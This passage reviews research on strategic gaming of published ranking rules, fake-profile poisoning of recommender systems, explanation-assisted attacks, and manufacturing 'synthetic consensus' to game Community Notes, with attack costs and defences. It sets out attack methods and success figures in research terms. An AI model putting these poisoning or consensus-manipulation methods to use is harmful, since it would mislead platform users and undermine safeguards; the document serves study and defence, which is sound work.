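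Suppose half the applicants are talented, and glasses are worn by 80% of the talented applicants and 20% of the untalented ones. A talented worker produces 1.6 and an untalented one nothing. Education raises either worker's output by 0.4, and costs a talented applicant 0.5 and an untalented one 1.2. The wage is 1. If nobody gets an education while the rule is secret, the firm hires the applicants with glasses, who produce 1.28 on average, and makes a profit of 0.28 on each. A talented applicant then has an 80% chance of being hired. Education could raise that by at most 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 to her, less than the 0.5 it costs.

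After publication, every applicant wears glasses. The talented applicants study, and the firm hires only them. It hires as many people as before, but each produces 2, so the profit per worker rises from 0.28 to 1. The talented applicants are worse off, because their wage minus the cost of studying is 0.5, whereas they could previously expect 0.8. Publication does not necessarily cause these changes, since the talented applicants might also study under secrecy if they expected the firm to require education.

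The applicants lose in most cases where the firm in this model gains from publishing its rule. Both can gain if education is moderately expensive and costs talented applicants only slightly less than the others. Every applicant then studies and the firm hires them all, which is profitable if education raises their productivity enough. Wang and colleagues also find that the firm may prefer to publish the rule when the correlational feature predicts talent well and to keep it secret when the feature predicts talent badly, because a good predictor gives talented applicants less reason to study.

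All this requires a causal feature that people can improve and the firm can observe. For an online shop, that might be delivery time. If the shop's rule rewards only the wording of product titles, publishing it will just lead sellers to rewrite their titles.

### Whether secrecy stops gaming

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, take it for granted that secrecy works. In their model, a designer sorts people into a fixed number of grades according to their true quality. Each person wants a grade that reflects this quality plus some personal bias, and shades the data accordingly if the algorithm is transparent. If it is secret, everyone reports truthfully. The price of transparency is the designer's error in the transparent case divided by the error in the secret case:

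price of transparency = (error from shaded data + error from grading the resulting estimates) / error from grading the truth

The result assumes that quality and bias follow normal distributions, that the loss from an error is proportional to its square, and that the designer knows statistically how much people misreport. It also assumes that misreporting carries no penalty in itself, so people hold back only because they want a grade that is somewhat too high, not the highest possible.

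If bias varies as much as quality and is unrelated to it, the formula gives a price of transparency of about 3 for four grades and about 9 for eight. The price rises because finer grades make the designer's error very small when everyone is truthful but don't reduce the damage from shaded data. The price can never be below 1 in this model, since no report can be more useful to the designer than the truth. Akyol and colleagues can therefore calculate how large the loss from transparency would be if secrecy made people truthful, but their model cannot show whether secrecy has that effect.

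Hardt and colleagues doubted this, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA. The paper models a firm that uses a rule designed to withstand gaming but does not publish it, so people respond to their own estimate of the rule. The "price of opacity" is the firm's error when people have to estimate the rule minus its error when they know it.

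In the invented shop, the rule designed to withstand gaming was the threshold of 0.7. Suppose the shop keeps it secret and sellers believe it is 0.6. Those between 0.4 and 0.6 pad their descriptions just enough to reach 0.6, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 do nothing because they think they are safe. The shop rejects both groups, and therefore wrongly rejects every good seller below 0.7, or 20% of all sellers. Publishing the threshold would have avoided these errors, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points.

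| What sellers believe the threshold to be | Share of all sellers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.69 | 20% |
| 0.70 (correct) | 0% |
| 0.71 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 10% |

Believing the threshold is 0.69 does as much damage as believing it is 0.60, because sellers who game do only as much as they think necessary and fall short in both cases. If sellers think the threshold is higher than it is, the only losers are good sellers who think it is out of reach. The damage also depends on how cautious sellers are. If sellers who believed the threshold was 0.69 aimed for 0.72 to be safe, everyone from 0.52 upwards would get in.

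Ghalme and colleagues give a general condition under which secrecy makes a firm less accurate. They prove that everyone who gets a different verdict because the rule is secret would have been accepted under the published rule and is rejected under the secret one. Rejecting any unqualified people in this group corrects errors the published rule made, so these corrections cannot outnumber that rule's errors. If the group is more than twice as large as the published rule's error rate, secrecy must therefore add more errors than it removes. In the shop, the group is 20% of sellers and the published threshold of 0.7 makes no errors, so the condition holds.

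They also ran simulations with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Each simulated applicant inferred the rule from a sample of decisions about other people. With small samples, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and with 4,096 decisions per applicant it still lowered it by about 4. With the smallest samples, the lender also rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted had they known the rule. This puts people with few connections at a disadvantage, since they see fewer decisions to learn from. The loan data were real, but the applicants' gaming was simulated, and "qualified" meant that Prosper had given the applicant a good risk grade, not that the applicant had repaid a loan.

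The price of opacity can be negative. If the shop's secret threshold is 0.5 and sellers believe it is 0.4, all those who game the rule aim too low and the shop makes no errors, whereas publishing the threshold of 0.5 would lead it to wrongly admit 20%. A shop that knew its sellers always guess 0.1 too low could exploit this. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm can learn a good secret rule if it knows how people will respond to every rule it might choose, but they consider it more realistic to assume that the firm has to guess.

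A platform could also choose its rule at random and publish only the odds. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2024), Ahmadi, Blum and Yang study this for a platform that judges people one after another, in an order chosen by an adversary. They count how many more mistakes the platform makes than the best fixed rule would. If people know only the odds when they respond, the extra mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of cases. If the platform draws a rule and shows it to them first, an algorithm exists that limits the extra mistakes to a share of cases that shrinks toward zero as cases accumulate. The random draw helps because the adversary must choose the next person before it happens. Showing people the drawn rule helps those who deserve acceptance to get it, which also reduces the platform's mistakes.

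### When the platform is the manipulator

Platforms, like sellers, can manipulate rankings. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, study a platform that earns more from one product than from another and chooses which one each shopper sees first. They ask what happens to shoppers when the platform has to make its rule transparent, meaning that shoppers understand it.

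Suppose product B is familiar and worth 0.5 to every shopper. Product A is new, more profitable for the platform, and worth 1 to the shoppers it suits and nothing to the rest. The platform knows from its data whom A suits, but the shoppers don't. For four in five shoppers, the "searchers", looking at the second product takes time and effort worth 0.1. For the rest, the "captives", it takes too much, so they buy whichever product comes first. A shopper who looks at A has a 20% chance of learning from the reviews whether it suits her, and otherwise learns nothing.

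Putting a product first steers shoppers towards it, because looking further takes effort. It can also inform them, if the rule depends on what suits them. If the rule is secret, shoppers have to guess what the first position means, and the platform can't change their guess by changing the rule. If they took the first position as a good sign, the platform would want to put A first for everyone. So unless shoppers are fairly optimistic about A from the start, the only stable outcome is that A always comes first and they learn nothing from its position.

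Once shoppers understand the rule, the platform can persuade them by choosing what they can infer from the first position. Suppose A suits 20 shoppers in 100, a moderate prior belief in this example. The platform's best transparent rule puts A first for all 20 and for 30 of the other 80. A searcher who sees A first then knows there is a 20/50, or 40%, chance that it suits her. This is just enough to make her buy it, since going on to B would get her 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The 50 shoppers who see B first know that B suits them better and can buy it without searching. Captives, searchers and the platform all gain.

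Now suppose A suits only 10 shoppers in 100. A rule of the same kind could put A first for only 25 shoppers, and captives who see B first never buy A. The platform does better by reversing the rule. It puts B first for the 10 shoppers whom A suits and for 8 others, and it puts A first for the remaining 82, whom A doesn't suit. The captives among the 82 buy A anyway. Searchers who see B first know there is a 10 in 18 (56%) chance that A suits them, which is just enough to make them look further, and most of them buy A. Under this rule, 92 of the 100 shoppers see the less suitable product first, although they all understand how the rule works.

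The table gives the average value that shoppers get from their purchase, minus any search cost.

| Shoppers whom A suits | What the platform does | Captives | Searchers | Shoppers who buy A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 | Secret rule, A always first | 0.20 | 0.42 | 23% |
| | Transparent display rule | 0.45 | 0.47 | 45% |
| | Transparent recommendation, A always first | 0.20 | 0.42 | 55% |
| 10 in 100 | Secret rule, A always first | 0.10 | 0.41 | 22% |
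| | Transparent display rule | 0.09 | 0.42 | 30% |
| | Transparent recommendation, A always first | 0.10 | 0.41 | 38% |

The pattern holds more generally in the model. At moderate priors, transparency benefits everybody. At low priors it always harms captives, while searchers gain only if the product page seldom reveals whether A suits them, relative to the cost of searching. At high priors the platform puts A first for everyone even under a transparent rule. (The paper's closing discussion swaps the low and moderate cases, which contradicts its own propositions.)

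In the rows on recommendations, the platform can also send a separate message, such as a "recommended for you" label, under a rule that shoppers understand. The platform then always puts A first and uses only the message to inform shoppers. In the moderate case, the 50 shoppers who used to see B first now see A first with a message that recommends B. Searchers must incur the search cost to follow this advice, and captives can't follow it. The other 50 get a recommendation of A that is just strong enough to make searchers stop looking, so on average it has no value to them. Shoppers end up only as well off as they were under secrecy, and A sells more than in any of the earlier cases.

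Boleslavsky and colleagues therefore propose requiring a platform to make any product it recommends easy to inspect and buy. This would stop the platform from recommending one product while displaying another. It would bring back the shoppers' gain at moderate priors, but also the captives' loss at low priors.

In the model, when the rule is secret and the prior is low or moderate, the platform ignores what it knows about each shopper and shows everyone the same product first. Publishing the rule makes personalisation worthwhile for the platform. Whether shoppers benefit depends on whether the platform uses their data to show them products that suit them or products that don't. These results assume that shoppers can work out exact probabilities from the rule. Only experiments can show whether real users adapt this way.

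### What the models leave out

All these models include a rule that people could understand if the platform published it. A feed that ranks posts by predicted replies has no such rule. The company can publish the weight of a reply, but the prediction comes from a trained model that even its engineers can't summarise in a sentence. Creators who know the weights still have to guess which posts the model will rank highly. They may be more like the sellers who believed the threshold was 0.69 than those who knew the true one, and in that example a better guess brought no improvement unless it was exactly right. The model also learns from creators' responses, so what they are trying to guess keeps changing.

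Most of the models also ignore competition for a limited number of places. The invented shop admits everyone who reaches the threshold, but a ranking has only one first place. Suppose the shop has room for half its sellers and admits those with the highest scores. If every seller adds 0.2, the order stays the same and the best half still gets in, but a seller who stops gaming risks losing their place. If only half the sellers game, regardless of quality, gaming sellers with quality between 0.4 and 0.5 take the places of honest sellers between 0.5 and 0.6. The harm from publishing the rule then depends on how many sellers game, which no seller decides alone. Boleslavsky and colleagues model two sellers who compete by offering the platform commissions but cannot game the ranking. They find that transparency never lowers the platform's profit and sometimes raises it.

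Fake accounts weaken the case for both secrecy and publication. In these models, each person has one identity and pays to change their own features. A seller with ten accounts could enter the shop with ten different scores and narrow down a secret threshold by seeing which accounts the shop accepts. She could also use the accounts to praise her own products. The threshold of 0.7 worked because no bad seller could add more than 0.2 to their score, and to set a threshold this way, a shop has to know how much praise a seller can buy.

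## Attack experiments on rating data

The proofs about fake ratings cover only recommenders that meet certain conditions. To see how other recommenders hold up, researchers attack copies of them.

### How an experiment runs

Researchers usually take a public data set, such as film ratings from the MovieLens website or product reviews from Amazon, and choose a target item to promote. They train a recommender with and without a small number of fake profiles, and compare how many real users would be recommended the target.

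Researchers usually measure an attack's success by the hit ratio, the share of users who have the target item among their top 10 or 20 recommendations. If this ratio rises from 1 user in 1,000 to 2, researchers can report an increase of 100% or of 0.1 percentage points. When the aim is to demote an item, they often measure the average change in its predicted rating instead.

Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 48 papers on attacks, describe attackers as limited by what they know, what they can spend and how well they can hide. Early attacks required little knowledge. They filled each profile by a fixed rule, for instance with ratings close to every item's average, and defenders who had worked out the rule could recognise the profiles. Newer attacks search for the most effective fakes:

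choose F to maximise H(target; model trained on D and F)

Here D is the honest data, F is the set of fake profiles and H is the hit ratio. Attackers rarely have access to the real model, so they usually train a substitute on whatever data they have, solve the problem for the substitute and hope that the same fake profiles will work on the real model. The outcome therefore depends partly on how much data the experimenters assume an attacker can get.

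### More expressive models are not always easier to poison

A neural network can represent more complicated patterns of taste than matrix factorisation, so it may fit each person more closely. If a close fit helps attackers, neural recommenders should be easier to poison.

In *Balancing Accuracy Robustness and Explainability in E-Commerce Recommender Systems*, Alohali (2026) reports results that seem to confirm this. The experiment compared a neural model with matrix factorisation on Amazon reviews of electronics. The neural model was more accurate, placing a product held back for testing in the user's top ten 24% of the time, against 15% for matrix factorisation. Alohali then added 20 fake profiles to the 9,716 real ones (0.21%). Recommendations of the target product rose by 47% in the matrix-factorisation model and by 143% in the neural one.

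But the two percentages measure different things. For matrix factorisation, Alohali counted a recommendation whenever the model predicted a rating of at least 4, which it did for 544 of 1,000 users before the attack and 801 after it. For the neural model, Alohali counted only a place in the top ten, and the number of users rose from 7 to 17. The attack added 257 users by the first measure and 10 by the second. With 544 of 1,000 users already counted before the attack, the matrix-factorisation figure could have risen by at most 84%, so it could not have matched the neural model's 143%.

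The experiment shows that 20 fake profiles can affect both models, but it doesn't show which model is more vulnerable. It also used only one data set and one target product. Alohali removed users with fewer than ten reviews, which excluded newcomers, who are especially easy to mislead according to the proofs.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same measure for every model in *IndirectAD*. Their attackers have the records of half the users but do not know which model the platform runs. To promote an item that the targeted users would not normally like, the attackers use fake profiles to associate it with another item that is easier to recommend to those users. They design the profiles using matrix factorisation as a substitute for the platform's model. Mao and colleagues tested the profiles on matrix factorisation and on two neural models, ItemAE and Mult-VAE, which learn to compress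 and reconstruct users' records.

The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of targeted users who had the item in their top 20. The fake profiles amounted to about 0.1% of the users whose records the attackers had.

| Data | Fake profiles | Matrix factorisation | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 1.14 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 9 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
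| Steam games | 15 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MovieLens films | 3 | 1.16 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

No model was consistently the easiest to poison. Matrix factorisation may look more vulnerable here than it is, because the attackers designed their fake profiles using a model of the same type. The numbers of people are also small. The percentages for Amazon books fit a target group of about 1,050 readers, so 1.14% is 12 readers and 0.76% is 8. Still, an older attack with the same number of fake profiles reached at most one reader in that group.

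Other recent work doesn't show a consistent order either. In *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024) used attacks to lower a popular film's predicted rating in both a neural model and a standard statistical one, but the neural results varied greatly from run to run. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) reports that an attack on a single neural model worked much better in one setting than in another. The paper attributes the difference to how easily the injected data could reach the predicted score. If so, a platform may gain more by controlling which data can influence a score than by choosing a simpler model.

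The expressiveness of a model is only a rough stand-in for personalisation. Mao and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing attacks on readers with similar tastes to attacks on readers chosen at random. With 0.1% fake profiles and matrix factorisation, the promoted book reached 1.14% of the similar readers and 0.40% of the random ones. The figures were 0.76% and 0.28% for one neural model, and 0.76% and 0.50% for the other. Shared tastes made it easier to find an associated item that would appeal to the whole group. Personalisation thus helps a manipulator such as the seller of diet pills, who wants to reach a particular kind of person, more than one who wants to reach everybody.

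### Explanations can help attackers

A counterfactual explanation shows which of a user's past actions led to a recommendation, which the user's record alone doesn't reveal. This information is useful to anyone trying to build a substitute for the recommender.

Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Explanations*, tested an attack based on this idea. The attacker sees part of the platform's data and can request recommendations and counterfactual explanations. The attacker trains a substitute model on the data and the explanations, then uses it to design fake profiles. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on two neural recommenders, NCF and RCF, trained on film ratings from MovieLens and business ratings from Yelp. They compared it with two other attacks that search for effective fake profiles, and with a simpler one that pairs the target item with popular items.

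The table compares hit ratios for the new attack and the best competing attack when fake users made up 5% of all users. A hit means that at least one of five target items appeared in a user's top ten.

| Data and model | Best rival, 80% of training data | New attack, 80% | Best rival, 30% of training data | New attack, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NCF | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| MovieLens, RCF | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
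| Yelp, NCF | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Yelp, RCF | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The new attack's hit ratio was 3% to 6% higher than its best rival's with 80% of the training data, and roughly 18% to 33% higher with 30%. With 0.5% fake users and 80% of the data, it did slightly worse than a rival in three of the four cases. The absolute size of the effect is unclear because the paper's units are inconsistent. According to the caption, the table's values are hit ratios multiplied by 100, so 0.91 would mean fewer than one user in a hundred, but the text describes one gap of 0.05 as 5% and another of 0.06 as 0.6%.

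These gains also don't measure how much the explanations helped the attacker, because Chen and colleagues gave the counterfactual data to the rival attacks as well. They did find that a substitute model trained with explanations was more accurate than one trained without them. Explanations therefore plausibly help the attacker, but a more accurate substitute isn't necessarily better at promoting an item.

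The experiment also assumes that the attacker can get an explanation for any user and any item. A "why am I seeing this?" button normally explains only the user's own recommendations. An attacker could press it from fake accounts, but would learn about the histories of those accounts rather than about real people. The result is therefore a stronger argument against explaining other people's recommendations to anyone who asks than against explaining to users their own.

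Even without explanations, recommendations can reveal private information. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011), in *"You Might Also Like"*, showed how to infer individuals' private transactions from the "related items" lists that sites such as Amazon publish. Suppose Nina has publicly reviewed six little-known books, and an acquaintance monitors the related-items lists for all six. If a guide to divorce law rises in several of those lists in the same week, someone who bought that unusual combination of books has probably bought the guide too, and that person is likely to be Nina. The inference is easier with obscure items, because a single purchase can visibly change their lists.

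Keeping the ranking rule secret would not protect Nina, because the lists themselves reflect what she did and the acquaintance needs neither the site's code nor its model. Calandrino and colleagues also described an active version in which fake accounts copy what the attacker already knows of a person's history. A nearest-neighbour recommender may then suggest to those accounts other things the person has bought.

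### Attackers can change explanations

Attackers may also want to change the explanations people see. Alohali tested this on a third model, which matches the words in a user's reviews with the words in reviews of a product. LIME, a common explanation tool, listed the words that contributed most to the match. The attack replaced words with synonyms until the match score fell below a threshold. Of all the words listed before or after the attack, 24% were on both lists. Two lists of ten words with four in common would have about the same overlap (4/16, or 25%).

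Much of this change may not be due to the skill of the attack. Replacing words with random synonyms gave a similarity of 28%. Even a perfectly accurate list would change, since it can't include "sturdy" once "robust" has replaced it in the review. Alohali compares the 24% with a normal range of 85% to 92%, but that range comes from other studies of LIME on unaltered text. Alohali also acknowledges that LIME can be unstable without an attack.

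*The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers instead of recommenders, using data on credit, diabetes and crime. For a rejected loan applicant, a counterfactual explanation names a small change that would get the loan approved, such as earning €2,000 more. An attacker who adds misleading examples to the training data can move the boundary between acceptance and rejection away from the applicant, so that she needs to earn €5,000 more instead.

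Artelt and colleagues tested all 36 combinations of three data sets, three kinds of classifier and four ways of generating explanations. The required change grew in 33 of them. Poisoning 10% of the data was enough for two of the explanation methods, but the other two, which look for realistic changes, needed 20% and 40%. These shares are about a hundred times those in the recommender experiments of Alohali and of Mao and colleagues, so it remains unclear whether a few fake profiles could distort a recommender's explanations as much. Artelt and colleagues used counterfactual explanations to construct the poisoned examples, which supports the concern that explanations can help attackers.

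After such an attack, the explanation may still be accurate, because the poisoned classifier does require the larger change. The applicant therefore can't detect the attack by checking whether the advice works. The operator, however, can compare explanations over time, and Alohali suggests treating a sudden change in them as a warning. The operator would first need to know how much they normally vary.

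### What defences cost

Wang and colleagues divide defences into those that filter out suspicious data before training and those that make the training itself more robust.

Filters score each profile for how suspicious it looks. Mao and colleagues tested a published detector on their attack and found that a fake profile scored higher than a genuine one in at most 22% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With a simple detector that looks for unusual combinations of items, the figure was 72%. It fell to 61% when the attackers made their pattern less regular, but the promoted book then reached only 0.40% of users instead of 0.74%.

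Fake profiles are so rare that even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a platform has a million users, 500 of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine users. It flags 450 fakes and about 10,000 real people, so 96% of its alarms are false. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine user in 2,200. Removing flagged users automatically would silence many honest people, and checking them manually would take time. Archimbaud and colleagues warn that standard outlier-detection tools may discard a whole category of genuine ratings, such as all one-star ratings.

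Archimbaud and colleagues prefer a method that keeps every rating but limits the influence of extreme ones. Like matrix factorisation, it fills the gaps in a table of ratings. Such methods usually minimise squared errors, so a rating four stars away from the prediction counts 16 times as much as a rating one star away. The researchers tried several alternatives. One minimises absolute errors, so the distant rating counts only four times as much. Another also caps each error at two stars, so the distant rating counts only twice as much.

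The robust method was tested on MovieLens with fake profiles that gave a popular film the lowest rating. The fake profiles numbered 10% to 20% of the film's existing ratings. The film's predicted rating hardly changed under the robust method but fell under standard matrix completion and the neural model. Without an attack, the robust method's predictions were off by 0.73 stars on average, compared with 0.69 for the most accurate alternative and 0.77 to 0.81 for two versions of the neural model. On ratings from Yahoo! Music, the robust method was more accurate than standard matrix completion even without an attack.

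The test film was a favourable case because honest ratings outnumbered fake ones by at least five to one. The method relies on an honest majority, which a new product with three honest ratings and ten fake ones would not have. The attacks also followed standard patterns, but an attacker who knew about the defence might choose less extreme ratings.

Differential privacy limits the influence of each profile whatever its ratings look like. It adds random noise during training or to the results, so that for every possible output

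Pr(output after one profile changes) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr(output before)

A smaller ε means a stricter limit. If k profiles change, the probability can grow by a factor of at most e<sup>kε</sup>. With 20 fake profiles, this factor is 1.2 if ε is 0.01 and 7.4 if ε is 0.1. If ε is 1, it is about 485 million, which is no protection. Ruling out the rise from 7 to 17 recommendations that Alohali measured in the neural model would require an ε below ln(17/7)/20, or about 0.044.

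An invented example shows how much noise such a strict limit requires. A shop wants to publish the average of a product's 50 ratings, each from 1 to 5. Changing one rating can move the average by up to 4/50, or 0.08 stars. The standard method adds noise with an average size of 0.08/0.044, or 1.8 stars, which makes the average useless. For a product with 5,000 ratings, the noise is only 0.018 stars. People with unusual tastes would lose most of what makes their recommendations personal, while people who like popular products would hardly notice the noise. But the same noise would make it harder to work out from related-item lists what Nina bought.

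Alohali sees a general "trilemma" in which designers cannot maximise accuracy, robustness and explainability together. The paper expresses this as

accuracy + robustness + explainability ≤ C(B)

where C(B) is a limit that depends on the available resources B. Alohali presents this as a conjecture, not a proven result. The inequality alone doesn't establish a trade-off, because each of the three quantities has a maximum anyway. There is a trade-off only if real systems reach a limit below the sum of these maxima. Alohali's own results don't show this clearly. The word-matching model was by far the least accurate, putting the right product in the top ten only 2% of the time, yet its explanations changed more under attack than the neural model's. In the MovieLens tests by Archimbaud and colleagues, a designer who replaced the neural model with the robust method would have gained both accuracy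 and resistance to the attacks. Someone already using the most accurate method would have had to give up a little accuracy.

### Recorded ratings do not react

Mao and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms, partly because a recorded data set accepts every fake profile. The experiments also leave out the operator's staff, who might notice that an unknown book had suddenly become popular with one group of readers.

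A small share of fake profiles can be expensive. On a platform with a million users, 0.05% means 500 accounts. If the recommender learns only from purchases, and each account has to buy 20 books at $10, the attack costs $100,000. With matrix factorisation and this share of fakes, the promoted book reached 0.38% of a target group that made up about a tenth of the users. If the same percentages held on the larger platform, the attacker would reach about 380 people, for more than $260 each. If the recommender learns from clicks, the same attack may cost very little. The hit ratio is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the attack would be worth the money.

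Real users also respond to what they see. They may ignore the promoted book, or buy it and leave bad reviews that push it back down. They may also click on it out of curiosity, and the recommender could treat those clicks as further evidence of interest. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an attack that adds plausible review texts to its fake ratings, partly to avoid detection and partly to persuade people who read them. Researchers would have to show such reviews to people to find out whether they persuade anyone.

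## Tests of safeguards: Community Notes and user reports

Fake ratings target the recommender itself, but manipulators can also attack the safeguards around it. Many safeguards are easy to reach because they depend on users. Social networks ask people to report abuse, and some ask them to judge whether a fact-check is helpful. Anyone with an account can supply this input, which may lead the platform to label or remove a post. People can also learn how the platform turns their input into decisions, from published code or by watching what happens to the posts they report.

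Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, has all of these features. Contributors write short notes that add context to potentially misleading posts, other contributors rate the notes, and a bridging algorithm selects the ones that appear publicly. Outsiders can test this safeguard more thoroughly than most other safeguards because X publishes the code and the ratings.

### How the algorithm scores a note

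A contributor can rate a note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). The algorithm then applies matrix factorisation, as film recommenders do. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the predicted rating as

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> · f<sub>n</sub>

As in the formula for film ratings, μ is the average rating and i<sub>u</sub> is the rater's leniency. The viewpoint term, f<sub>u</sub> · f<sub>n</sub>, multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's slant. X uses one dimension of viewpoint, which typically corresponds to political orientation. The note intercept, i<sub>n</sub>, is the support that a note gets regardless of viewpoint. Community Notes uses only this intercept, and usually publishes a note if it exceeds 0.40.

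If the raters' numbers stay fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line. Each rater is a point, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the rating minus μ and i<sub>u</sub> on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's slant, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note intercept. Selvam and colleagues set both μ and i<sub>u</sub> to 0.17, so a "helpful" rating counts as 0.66 and a "not helpful" one as −0.34.

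Suppose there are two camps of raters, with viewpoints of −0.5 and +0.5. Two notes each get 100 ratings, 80 of them "helpful".

| | "Helpful" ratings from camp at −0.5 | "Helpful" ratings from camp at +0.5 | Height of line at −0.5 | Height of line at +0.5 | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | −0.34 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Bridging note | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

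The line for the one-sided note rises steeply from one camp to the other. The slope accounts for most of the note's support, leaving an intercept of 0.16. Another 1,000 supporters from the same camp wouldn't raise the intercept, because the line would still pass through the same two points. The bridging note has a flat line at 0.46, so the algorithm publishes only the bridging note, whereas a simple majority vote would have published both.

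This example leaves out the algorithm's penalty on large numbers, which matters most when only one camp rates a note. If every rater has a viewpoint number of +0.5 and calls the note helpful, any line that passes through 0.66 at that point fits the ratings perfectly. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for viewpoint numbers. A large intercept is therefore penalised more than a steep slope, and the line with the smallest penalty has an intercept of about 0.29. This is too low for the note to be published, even though everyone who rated it called it helpful.

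### Manufacturing agreement

The one-sided note needs supporters who appear to hold the opposing viewpoint. In the example, 19 accounts at −0.5 would raise its intercept to just over 0.40 by rating it helpful. The algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so accounts can build rating histories that make them appear to hold that opposing viewpoint. Selvam and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus.

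The researchers tested this on X's published data from January 2025, which contained 1.85 million notes and 127 million ratings. In a simulation, controlled accounts reached viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers then took notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. They repeatedly added whichever rating would raise a note's intercept most, and counted how many ratings it took to cross the threshold.

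The table gives the share of notes that crossed it with fewer than 10 added ratings.

| Notes with an intercept below | Accounts at −0.4 to 0.4 | Accounts at −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (25th percentile) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (publication threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Selvam and colleagues emphasise a figure of 10.7% for below-median notes with at least 10 ratings. This figure is based on the assumption that attackers can imitate the full range of viewpoints found among real raters. It falls to 7.0% within the range that the simulated accounts reached. Few notes in the lowest quarter were vulnerable, and no notes with an intercept below −0.05 were, so this attack works mainly on notes that already have some support.

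The study uses the algorithm's own scores to measure quality, but a note with a low intercept isn't necessarily false. Some of the vulnerable notes may be accurate ones that hadn't yet gained enough agreement.

The analysis also shows that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's intercept. Suppose all the existing raters are near −0.5 and call a note helpful. If someone at −1 then calls it unhelpful, the line tilts sharply down on the left and ends up higher at viewpoint zero. This requires existing raters to be tightly clustered on one side, and Selvam and colleagues expect it to be an attacker's best move only in rare cases. But an honest critic could unintentionally help a bad note get published in the same way.

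### What an attack costs, and what the test left out

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

cost = c<sub>m</sub> + n<sub>v</sub> × n<sub>a</sub> × c<sub>a</sub> + n<sub>v</sub> × c<sub>v</sub>

where c<sub>m</sub> is the cost of modelling the system, n<sub>v</sub> the number of ratings needed, n<sub>a</sub> the number of accounts needed per rating, c<sub>a</sub> the cost of an account and c<sub>v</sub> the cost of casting a rating. Modelling costs almost nothing. With ten ratings, one account for each, $3 a month for each account's phone number and five cents of labour per rating, the total is $30.50.

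This estimate is probably too low for a first attack. Accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate notes, and paying for ten phone numbers over that time would cost $180. The estimate also omits the work of building the accounts' histories. But an attacker could reuse the accounts and spread the cost over many notes.

The test left out other defences on X that make this reuse riskier. One looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, which become easier to detect each time a group acts together. Another recalculates a note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. A third requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but this adds little protection against accounts that already appear to come from both sides. Publication also attracts more raters, who may vote a bad note down again. The 10.7% therefore measures how exposed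 the central model is, not how many notes somebody could manipulate on X today.

Some of the simplifications could make attacks look harder than they are. Adding the best rating at each step may not find the smallest successful attack, and attackers could gain more influence by making their accounts look like harsh raters, whose approval counts for more.

X has since added a filter based on this research. Contributors can rate notes they come across, but X also asks them to rate particular notes. This filter recalculates each note's score using only the ratings X requested, and blocks publication if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X sampled 1% of raters for each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts per useful rating, and the cost in the example would rise to about $3,000.

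Selvam and colleagues prefer their filter to stricter identity checks, which would keep out legitimate contributors, and to a higher threshold, which would delay good notes. The filter lets everyone keep rating freely. But a score based on fewer ratings is noisier, so the filter could block some good notes by chance. The hundredfold rise in cost also comes from the cost model, not from a test of the whole system.

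Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for X, and a fifth was once an intern there. This helped them get a defence into the live system but also gives them an interest in the system's reputation. X released the filter's code before the paper came out, so outsiders can check how it works.

### Suppressing helpful notes

Attackers who want to suppress a note don't need to disguise themselves. In the two-camp example, 40 of the 50 raters in each camp supported the bridging note. If ten supporters in one camp changed their ratings to "not helpful", the height of the line at that camp would fall from 0.46 to 0.26, and the note intercept would fall to 0.36. A tenth of the raters would block a note that 70% still found helpful. Because bridging requires agreement from both sides, a minority on either side has considerable power to prevent publication.

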